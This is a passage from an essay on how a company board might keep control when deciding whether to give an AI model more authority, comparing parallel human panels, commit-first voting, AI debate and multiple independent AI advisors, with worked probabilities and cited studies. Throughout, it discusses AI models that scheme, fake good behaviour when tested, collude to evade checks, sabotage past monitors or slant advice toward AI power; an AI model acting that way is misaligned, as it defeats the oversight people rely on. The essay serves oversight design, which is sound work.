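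Greenblatt's version goes well beyond one board's vote, with up to hundreds of thousands of AI copies working at perhaps fifty times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do twelve and a half years of work in three months, but people would lose most of that work if they insisted on checking every step. He guesses that AIs with a good enough start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the dangers, even with a lead of only about a month over those dangers.

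This is also why Greenblatt wants companies to hand over decisions early, to the weakest AI that can do the job. They may instead keep building stronger models and put off the handoff, because handing over decisions sounds scarier than training a better model. They would then have less time left when they did it, and a model that is more likely to be a schemer.

He doesn't think this is safe. He says deferring in a rush "poses huge risks", and he would much prefer to get more time for safety work. His case for a rushed handoff applies when nobody can get that time. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* thought it could be right to hand over trust even with a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo replied that nobody should normalise trusting untrustworthy AIs merely because it will probably happen, though he too accepted that the alternatives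 could be worse. A board that is told there is no time should ask who made that judgement and whether they have tried to get more.

Bentham's Bulldog also supports handoff, arguing that AIs could surpass people in virtue, competence and speed, but wants it to happen more gradually. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should have stable values that still change for good reasons, be skilled at moral philosophy, and have done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. Before the full handoff, people should also spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

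AI-assisted review could serve as that trial period, but people would learn from it only if they recorded what the AI advised, what they would have decided without it, and how things turned out. A board that never wants to hand over its decisions might also hesitate to begin a trial designed to end in a handover.

### Advice that nobody can check

Greenblatt thinks an AI that isn't scheming against people can still be unfit for them to defer to. It must also be aligned and competent on tasks whose results they can't check, including messy conceptual work where feedback is poor or absent. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice quickly, such as code that doesn't run. They have less reason to fix bad strategic judgment, which may sound just like good judgment. A model with no hidden goal could therefore program very well and still give poor strategic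 advice.

This condition also applies to advice. If directors follow a recommendation they cannot check, the result depends on the AI's alignment and competence as much as if they had let it decide. They cannot check advice on whether a new model is trustworthy enough to run research, because the true answer may come too late or never. The condition matters far less when the AI does a calculation that directors can redo or quotes a log entry that they can look up.

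Greenblatt would check whether an AI meets the condition mostly by testing its behaviour on tasks people can check, then arguing that the results extend to tasks they can't. He would first have to rule out problems that make such tests misleading, including models that fake good behaviour, models that act differently because they notice the test, and tampered training data. Even then, he doesn't expect the tests to give high assurance, and he thinks the work would be a mess if developers had to do it in a few months.

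He sets the bar for judgment at roughly the level of leading human experts. Those experts disagree sharply about AI, but he thinks any of several he names, including Kaplan and Kokotajlo, would judge well enough. He also thinks the AIs could combine several ways of reasoning. Wei Dai, replying to *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, pointed out that the experts don't combine ways of reasoning themselves. Each acts on their own way of reasoning, and some help companies build advanced AI while others try to hinder them. The board has a similar problem, since equally good experts might vote differently on its request.

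A board can get useful help from an AI without settling any of this. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows in a formal model that being willing to delegate every decision to an AI requires total trust in its beliefs if its values match one's own, and near-perfect alignment if they don't. A board that only wants help searching logs doesn't need that much trust or alignment. Greenblatt likewise allows for deferring to AI on some tasks while people keep the others.

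### The Habermas Machine

In the best-known experiment on AI in group deliberation, participants could largely check the AI's work themselves. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system built at Google DeepMind on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system tries to write a statement that the whole group can endorse, rather than recommending a policy, and each member can see whether the statement reflects their own view.

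Participants worked in groups of about five, and each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then held what *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes as a simulated election. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winners. The participants ranked a few of these themselves, criticised the top one in writing, and voted on revised versions.

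To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate, paying them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

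The groups also became less divided. On average, the majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. Groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds that human mediators won, which suggests that the effect may be due more to mediation than to AI.

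A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results. Its groups tended to shift in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts.

Henrik Skaug Sætra doubts that this was deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he objects that the participants dealt with a machine instead of each other, and that nobody measured whether they came to trust or respect one another more. He also fears that people will question a statement less if they think its author is neutral. Weinberg makes a related complaint that AI summaries tend to drop unusual views and overstate agreement. But the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave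 minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up only 29% of the groups on average.

The bigger limitation for the board is that the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy. The machine cannot check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. If the directors are split because one of them has spotted a real danger, a statement everyone can endorse could make things worse. A mediator like this might help the board write up its disagreements, but the experiment is no evidence that it would help the board vote correctly.

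### If the planning is the point

A reader with experience in strategic foresight objected to automated scenario planning in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*. People often don't read the resulting reports, and much of the benefit comes from having the right people spend time together thinking about the future. If a machine does that thinking, decision-makers may lose the skill and care less about future generations. They may also consider fewer options, because the computer has already listed four and the people who know the organisation's unwritten habits no longer take part.

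The reader did not consider this objection fatal, and it mostly isn't. Scenario workshops are slow and expensive, so many boards would hold none without the tool, and those boards have no such skill to lose. A board that does hold workshops can write its own scenarios first and then run the tool to look for what it missed. The directors would still do their own thinking before the tool's list could narrow it. But this takes longer than using the tool alone, and a board that adopted the tool to save time will be tempted to skip writing its own scenarios.

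### When help becomes handoff

The harder objection is that directors will stop judging for themselves and vote however the AI advises. Defenders can answer that directors have always relied on briefings, and that what matters is whether they can test them. A board could require the AI to link every important claim to a record, have staff redo a random sample of its analyses by hand, and track when directors overruled it and who turned out to be right. If directors never overrule the AI, either its advice is excellent or they have stopped judging it, and the hand-checked sample would help the board tell which.

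This answer seems good as long as people can check the AI's advice, but it gets worse as the tools improve. Forethought expects that good enough forecasting systems might make it "almost mandatory to consult them". Only directors who voted against such a forecast would have to explain themselves. The AI would then have a large say in the outcome without anyone having decided to give it one. Before the board relies on advice it can no longer check, it should openly treat the change as an expansion of AI authority and vote on it separately.

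## Two panels, one with AI and one without

If every director reads the same AI's advice, nobody can tell afterwards how they would have voted without it. Running two panels in parallel, one with the AI's advice and one without, makes it possible to compare their votes.

For the request to let the newest model run AI research, the board might proceed like this:

1. A secretary who sits on neither panel words the question without AI and gives both panels the same file, containing the request, the test records and the model's work logs.
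2. The company draws both panels from one pool of candidates. Each panel has its own staff, and the two groups do not discuss the case with each other.
3. The assisted panel may use AI for forecasting, drafting options and discussion. The unassisted panel uses no AI for any of these, and only people vote on either panel.
4. Each panel writes down its verdict, its main reasons and what evidence would change its mind, and gives this to the secretary in a sealed envelope.
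5. The secretary opens both envelopes together. If the verdicts differ, a rule that the board chose beforehand determines what happens next.

AI will have produced some of the test records, so the unassisted panel should at least get the records themselves rather than an AI's summary of them. It will need more time or more staff to read them.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a small version of this set-up for court cases. Two groups of participants worked in separate rooms, and neither knew what the other was doing. Both used a website with the same legal requirements, case files and ten-minute countdown, but only one group's website showed an AI's recommendations. If a participant ran out of time, any requirement they had not finished counted as satisfied. A board should instead treat an unfinished review as a refusal, especially since the panel without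 AI is more likely to run out of time.

Keeping AI out of one group's work is harder in an ordinary workplace. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could write their reports with or without AI-supported software, but the list of waiting cases showed whether the AI had classified each one as normal. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases with the software, then switched it off for the rest, so the AI's labels affected which cases they read "without AI". One AI-written line on the front of the board's file could similarly influence the unassisted panel.

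### Three rules for disagreement

The simplest rule is that both panels must approve. The board then approves an unsafe request only if both panels do, but it refuses a safe request if either panel does. Compared with using the assisted panel alone, this rule can only reduce wrong approvals and only increase wrong refusals.

The board could instead investigate whenever the panels disagree, and accept their verdict when they agree. This avoids many of the wrong refusals, because one mistaken panel can no longer block a safe request. It also lets through some unsafe requests that one panel would have stopped. How many depends on how good the investigators are.

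Under a weaker rule, the unassisted panel can only delay approval, say for three months. The assisted panel then reads the objections and votes again, and its second vote is final. The number of wrong refusals stays close to what it would be with the assisted panel alone. Wrong approvals fall only if the objections, or something that happens during the delay, change the assisted panel's mind. If the panel's AI advisor is slanted, it will also help the panel answer the objections, so the rule is least likely to prevent wrong approvals caused by that slant.

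### A worked example

Here are some invented numbers. With a sound advisor, the assisted panel wrongly approves 5% of unsafe requests. With a slanted one, it wrongly approves 60%. The advisor is slanted with probability 10%, and nobody knows whether it is. The assisted panel's overall rate of wrong approvals is

$$0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.60=0.105$$

or 10.5%. The unassisted panel wrongly approves 20% of unsafe requests, whether or not the advisor is slanted. In this example, a slant would have to be much likelier than 10% before leaving AI out altogether reduced wrong approvals.

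Now suppose both panels must approve. If their errors are independent once we fix whether the advisor is sound or slanted, the rate of wrong approvals is

$$0.9\times 0.05\times 0.20+0.1\times 0.60\times 0.20=0.021$$

or 2.1%. If their errors overlap as far as possible, both panels approve an unsafe request as often as the less error-prone of the two does. That is 5% of the time when the advisor is sound and 20% when it is slanted, so the rate becomes

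$$0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.20=0.065$$

or 6.5%. Even then, adding the worse panel has removed over a third of the better panel's wrong approvals, because the unassisted panel doesn't get worse when the advisor is slanted.

The drawback of requiring both panels to approve is more wrong refusals. Suppose the assisted panel wrongly refuses 5% of safe requests and the unassisted panel 20%. If those errors are independent, both panels approve a safe request with probability 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, so the board wrongly refuses 24% of safe requests.

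If the panels' errors are independent, they disagree on about 26% of unsafe requests and 23% of safe ones. The table shows the results under each rule.

| Who decides | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted panel alone | 10.5% | 5% |
| Unassisted panel alone | 20% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 2.1% | 24% |
| Disagreement triggers an investigation that is right 80% of the time | 7.4% | 5.6% |
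| The same, but right 90% of the time | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Unassisted panel may only delay | 2.1% to 10.5% | 5% |

The range in the last row depends on how often objections lead the assisted panel to withdraw a wrong approval. The 5% figure is based on the assumption that they never lead it to withdraw a correct one. The rule would also delay 19% of safe requests by three months.

The best rule depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. If safe and unsafe requests are equally common, requiring both panels to approve is better than using the assisted panel alone when the loss from a wrong approval is more than about 2.3 times the benefit of a correct one. That threshold rises to about 4.8 if the panels' errors on unsafe requests overlap as much as possible. An investigation that is right 90% of the time is better than requiring both approvals until the loss is about eight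 times the benefit.

The board can use the same numbers to calculate how much each result should change its confidence. If it starts at even odds that a request is safe, the assisted panel's approval, considered by itself, raises the probability to 90%. Approval from both panels raises it to 97%. If the assisted panel approves and the unassisted panel refuses, the probability is only 69%. If the board needs to be more than 90% confident, the assisted panel's approval by itself would barely be enough, and a split verdict clearly would not be.

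### When both panels make the same mistake

The 2.1% is probably optimistic because the panels read the same file. Suppose a slanted AI also wrote the file's test summaries, and in those cases the unassisted panel wrongly approves 50% of unsafe requests instead of 20%. Even if the panels' errors are otherwise independent, requiring both to approve would let through 3.9% of unsafe requests. Investigating disagreements wouldn't catch shared mistakes, because the panels would agree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of AI screening of eye photographs, makes the same point about medical arbitration, which can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

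*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a large test of separate judgment. It studies a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person breaks any tie. The researchers simulated this by recombining over 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's answer and letting them decide. People who disagreed with correct AI advice accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas tiebreakers, who didn't see the advice, agreed with the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

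That is good evidence for keeping judgments separate, but not for giving AI a vote on AI's powers. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice and 17 points worse than people without it. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and a board that fears the AI is slanted can't assume similar accuracy.

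If the investigators in the worked example did no better than these tiebreakers, wrong approvals would come to almost 12%, which is worse than the assisted panel alone. (The comparison is crude, since a tiebreaker makes one quick judgment and investigators might have weeks.) An investigation therefore needs to produce new evidence, and investigators can use the sealed reasons to decide what to look for. For example, if the assisted panel approved because it expected the company's monitors to catch sabotage, and the unassisted panel refused because nobody had tested the monitors against a model that knew about them, the investigators can run that test.

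It is less clear whether the investigators should know which panel used AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had already read. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first, mainly because the radiologists rejected its false alarms. Telling them who had read first raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But they also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct detections of cancer. A sensible compromise would be for the investigators to write an assessment before they learn which panel used AI, then revise it if they have a reason to.

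### Team B and the choice of panel members

The choice of members can bias the unassisted panel before it reads anything, as the 1976 Team B exercise in American intelligence shows. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the National Intelligence Estimates were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. It persuaded George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, to let outside experts (Team B) study the same data as the government's analysts (Team A). The teams wrote their studies separately, with only occasional contact, then met formally to argue about them.

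The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that there had been three B teams. Two dealt with technical questions and worked well, with real give and take between the sides. The third dealt with Soviet objectives, and its members came from only one part of the range of expert opinion. Members of the advisory board, which already thought the estimates too low, had helped choose them. The committee concluded that this had "predetermined" the outcome. It also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders, and regretted that details had leaked to the press.

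Two senators on the committee disagreed. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the purpose of the exercise was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with them. He added that critics can call any panel biased if they dislike its findings. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee couldn't judge the quality of the two sides' work while refusing to ask which side was right.

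Wallop has a point, though judging Team B by its accuracy doesn't obviously help its case. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, Team B predicted that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had deployed only 235. Even if a one-sided panel is right, its verdict is poor evidence when anyone could have predicted it from the membership list. If a panel of convinced sceptics would refuse almost any expansion of AI authority, the board learns very little about this request from its refusal.

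This could easily happen by accident with parallel panels. People who distrust AI would volunteer for the unassisted panel and enthusiasts for the assisted one, so the verdicts would differ even if the AI's advice had no effect. The company could instead ask every candidate for a provisional view of the request, pair people with similar views and seniority, and toss a coin to decide which panel each joins. If the board also wants committed critics involved, which is roughly what Moynihan was defending, the critics can argue their case before both panels without voting.

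The success of the technical teams also suggests that the board should ask for separate answers to narrower questions, such as whether the tests covered attempts to disable monitoring, before it asks for a verdict. People can fit the same evidence to opposite views on whether a model will stay loyal once it has more power, much as they could on Soviet intentions.

The secretary should also deliver both verdicts to the board together, and neither panel should brief directors privately. In *Team B Intelligence Coups*, Mitchell treats the 1976 exercise as a forerunner of events before the 2003 Iraq war, when unofficial groups took misleading assessments straight to policymakers and undercut the intelligence agencies.

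### The commit-first rule

Two panels need twice as many reviewers as one, and the company must still find enough people who can judge such a request without AI. Under a commit-first rule, which needs only one panel, each reviewer records a verdict and reasons before seeing any AI advice, then reads the advice and may change the verdict. Many approved AI products for medical imaging already have the radiologist read the images first, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*.

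Some evidence suggests that reading order matters. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read an AI summary and other users' reviews before rating a product. The summary affected their ratings more when they read it first, while the users' reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Three experiments tested order on problems where it is possible to score the answers:

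- Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs.
- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4.
- Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave six groups of students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI whose answers were right on 13 of them.

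| Experiment | Score when people judged first | Score when people saw AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 90% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues | 82% | 85% |
| Natali and colleagues | 75% | 79% |

Participants who saw the AI first did slightly better every time, but none of these differences is strong evidence. The gap in the puzzle experiment was less than one puzzle per group, and the groups that discussed first had only one minute to consider the AI's answer. The two groups of doctors did not differ significantly in their overall scores, although those who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

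In all three experiments the AI did better than people working without it, so following it more closely was usually a good idea. Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at findings where they expected radiologists to agree about the right answer. When the AI was right, the radiologists who judged first were 94% accurate and those who saw the AI's answer first were 96% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. If these differences are real, judging first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it would improve accuracy overall if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, though, the differences could easily be noise.

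The opposite danger is that people commit to an answer first and then ignore the AI. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's output, and only about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) likewise note that asking for an independent prediction first reduces reliance on AI but can lead people to rely on it too little. They suggest having people and AI discuss each part of a decision separately. Directors could do something similar by recording an answer to each main question, such as whether the tests were adequate and whether the company could withdraw the permission in practice. Good advice could then change a director's answer to one question without overturning the whole verdict.

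The AI also needs to form its view separately. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it apparently didn't. When it had the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. If directors paste their verdicts into an AI and ask for a second opinion, it may mostly repeat their own. The secretary should give the AI only the file, save its advice before the directors vote, and release it afterwards.

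Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation doesn't seem to take much longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time, and Everett and colleagues found a difference of about a minute per case that was not statistically significant. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites research in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first decided faster and felt more confident, though this may not be an advantage if the recommendation is wrong.

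None of these experiments tested advice slanted towards giving AI more power. Their AIs made scattered mistakes, whereas a slanted advisor would push the directors the same way on every request. A commit-first rule would at least leave a record of that push. If five of seven directors moved from refusal to approval after reading the advice, the chair could ask each of them which fact changed their mind and have somebody check that fact.

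But if the AI's advice persuades every director, no one is left to object. A board that doesn't have the resources for two panels could have all its directors commit to a position before seeing the advice, then withhold it from two of them until after the final vote. If those two still want to refuse, the others should have to answer their reasons in writing before the approval takes effect.

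## Several independent AI advisors

Parallel panels and the commit-first rule protect human judgment from an AI's advice. A board could also try to get better advice by consulting several AI systems from different developers, keeping them from communicating, and treating any disagreement between them as a warning.

For the request to let the newest model run AI research, the secretary might send the same file to five models, none of them the model under review. Each first gives its own verdict and reasons. The secretary then assigns roles. An advocate makes the best case for approval, a critic the best case for refusal, and a fact-checker compares both cases with the test records and work logs.

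The models have to give their own verdicts before the secretary assigns their tasks. The board should worry when those verdicts differ, or when the fact-checker finds a claim that the logs don't support. Disagreement between the advocate and the critic isn't a warning sign, because they will disagree about every request, as the secretary told them to.

### Drexler's argument about collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued for arrangements like this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He adapted the argument for a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. Drexler assumes that each AI system may be far more capable than any person and may give deceptive answers to pursue its own goals. He disagrees with the many people who conclude that using several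 such systems to check one another would fail because the systems would collude. He argues that collusion is easy in some conditions and hard in others, and that people can choose the conditions.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What the board could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Consult five advisors instead of two |
| A plan that works even if some defect | A plan that fails if anyone defects | Postpone the vote if any advisor raises an objection that people can check |
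| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Use different developers and opposed tasks |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Give each advisor the file but not the others' answers |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | One-off decisions with little to observe | Start each advisor afresh, with no memory of earlier requests |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge | Don't tell advisors which other models the board is consulting |

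The last column applies Drexler's conditions to the board. Drexler thinks the conditions in the middle column are practical and often desirable anyway. People who want good answers already have reason to ask for competing proposals and have different critics attack them. In his scheme, AI systems compete to propose plans and find problems with them, but people choose between the plans.

The scheme relies heavily on the critics being different. Suppose the research division's request contains a hidden fault, and each critic has a 30% chance of finding it. If those chances are independent, all five critics miss the fault about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If the critics are so alike that they all miss the same things, all five miss it 70% of the time.

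Some AI safety researchers doubt that Drexler's conditions would hold back systems much cleverer than people. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they might cooperate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. Defenders answer that people would stop using any system they caught lying, so a system that lies risks being dropped if any of the others exposes it. Neither side has a proof. A simpler problem for the board is that its advisors could all give the same wrong answer without colluding.

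### Debate before a human judge

The smallest version of the proposal has two AIs argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest large test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

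Each participant chose which of two statements was true, read an AI debate about them, and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

| What participants had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI arguing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
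| A debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting scores. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the single-AI group's small decline was not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar difference for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among judges with mainstream views, hearing from a single AI lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

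If directors are going to hear an AI argue for approval, they should probably hear another argue against it, but they shouldn't expect too much from the debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, over 40% of individual judges still chose the wrong statement after the debate, where guessing would be wrong half the time. Discussing the debate in groups didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, so directors might do better to vote separately straight after the debate.

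According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. The board's case is fairly favourable in this respect because the AIs could read all the logs, though somebody would have to look up the passages they quote.

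Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI looks less promising. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

Both debaters were the same model, so these results concern the benefit of hearing two sides and provide little evidence about the benefit of consulting different AIs. A debate can correct one-sided argument, but it can't bring up a danger that neither debater recognises. A model that leans towards AI might also argue more skilfully for approval than against it.

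### The mathematics of similar advisors

Suppose *n* advisors each estimate the probability that the new model is trustworthy. Their errors all have variance *s*², and *r* is the correlation between any two advisors' errors. The board averages the estimates. The variance of the average contains *n* terms for the advisors' own variances and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs, all divided by *n*²:

$$\frac{ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2}=s^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r\right)$$

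If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and five advisors cut the variance to a fifth. If *r* is 0.5, five advisors only cut it to 0.6*s*², which is what 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent advisors would achieve. In general, *n* advisors are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* but never reaches it, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of advisors is worth more than two.

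A slant common to all the advisors is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Let each advisor's error be *b* + *eᵢ*, where *b* is the shared slant and *eᵢ* is the rest of that advisor's error, which averages zero. The expected squared error of the average is then

$$b^2+s^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r\right)$$

and *b*² stays the same however many advisors the board consults.

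Adding more advisors can make a shared slant more dangerous. Suppose the evidence justifies 82% confidence in the model, but the board needs more than 90% to approve. Every advisor overestimates by 10 points in AI's favour, and the rest of its error is independent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. A single advisor would give a figure above 90% about 60% of the time, whereas the average of 25 advisors would be above 90% about 89% of the time. Averaging reduces the random error that sometimes kept a single advisor's figure from exceeding 90%, so the board would get the wrong answer more often.

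The correlation between the advisors' errors would not reveal this, because statisticians calculate it after subtracting each advisor's average error. It can therefore be zero even when all the advisors lean the same way. The advisors would also mostly agree with one another, so a board that relies on disagreement as a warning would miss the problem.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared somewhat more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

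*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure of similarity that excludes the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, which is a problem if the board's fact-checker resembles its advocate.

The trend seems to have continued with newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a question. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Errors by frontier models from different developers were about as correlated as errors by three Gemini models.

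In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities.

| Study | Advisors | Average correlation | Worth in independent advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Three frontier models from three developers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
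| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Asking one model thirty times is therefore hardly better than asking it once. The last column measures independent information and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right, but majority votes also gained little or nothing over the best single model. Kohli's nine models scored 72.0% together, and the best of them scored 71.8% alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%.

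Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of those fifteen models gave the correct answer, and that answer often lost the vote. This suggests that when an advisor dissents, a board should check the disputed point rather than simply outvote the advisor.

Kohli's figures allow a rough estimate of how well such a warning works. The nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 questions. Those questions included about 250 of the majority's 280 wrong answers, so disagreement flagged 90% of the mistakes. It also flagged about 60% of the correct answers. A board that investigated every disagreement would do a lot of unnecessary work. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. (Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and some of the questions were ambiguous.)

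The average correlation can also understate how often all the models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that fifteen frontier models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more often than a standard statistical model predicts from their average correlation. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 16 such questions in one set and 6 in the other.

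Some studies find less overlap between models' errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, although a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a formula that had learned how several models' errors differed made better forecasts than any one of them, though a prediction market still did better than every model. The amount of overlap depends on the task, and none of these studies measured it on decisions about AI authority.

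AI models can also share a slant when they forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that had already resolved. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, but this probably overstates how similar their judgment was. Spiro measured each error against what actually happened, so a surprising event made all three models wrong together, and would have made sensible independent forecasters wrong too.

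A board could detect this lean by asking each question both ways. If an advisor gives a 60% chance that the monitors will catch sabotage and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance that they won't, its answers add up to 115% instead of 100%. That check wouldn't reveal a lean towards AI, which researchers have reported in every model they tested for it.

### Finding advisors that really differ

Choosing the five advisors from different companies is clearly not enough to make them independent. Spiro suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they learn from much of the same internet text, go through similar training on human feedback, and have broadly similar designs. Nobody has established how much each factor contributes. Hossain and colleagues tried one common kind of further training on three small models, and it didn't make their errors more alike.

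There is better evidence for mixing stronger and weaker models. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the correlation between frontier models and smaller open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) averaged 0.07. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent advisors, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the weaker models made more mistakes. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

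The board could also vary its advisors' methods and evidence. One might read the work logs, another might run new tests on the model, and a third might be an ordinary statistical program that estimates how often the company has had to withdraw permissions. This seems sensible, since a statistical program is unlikely to share a language model's habits of reasoning. However, varying advisors in this way hasn't been tested as mixtures of language models have.

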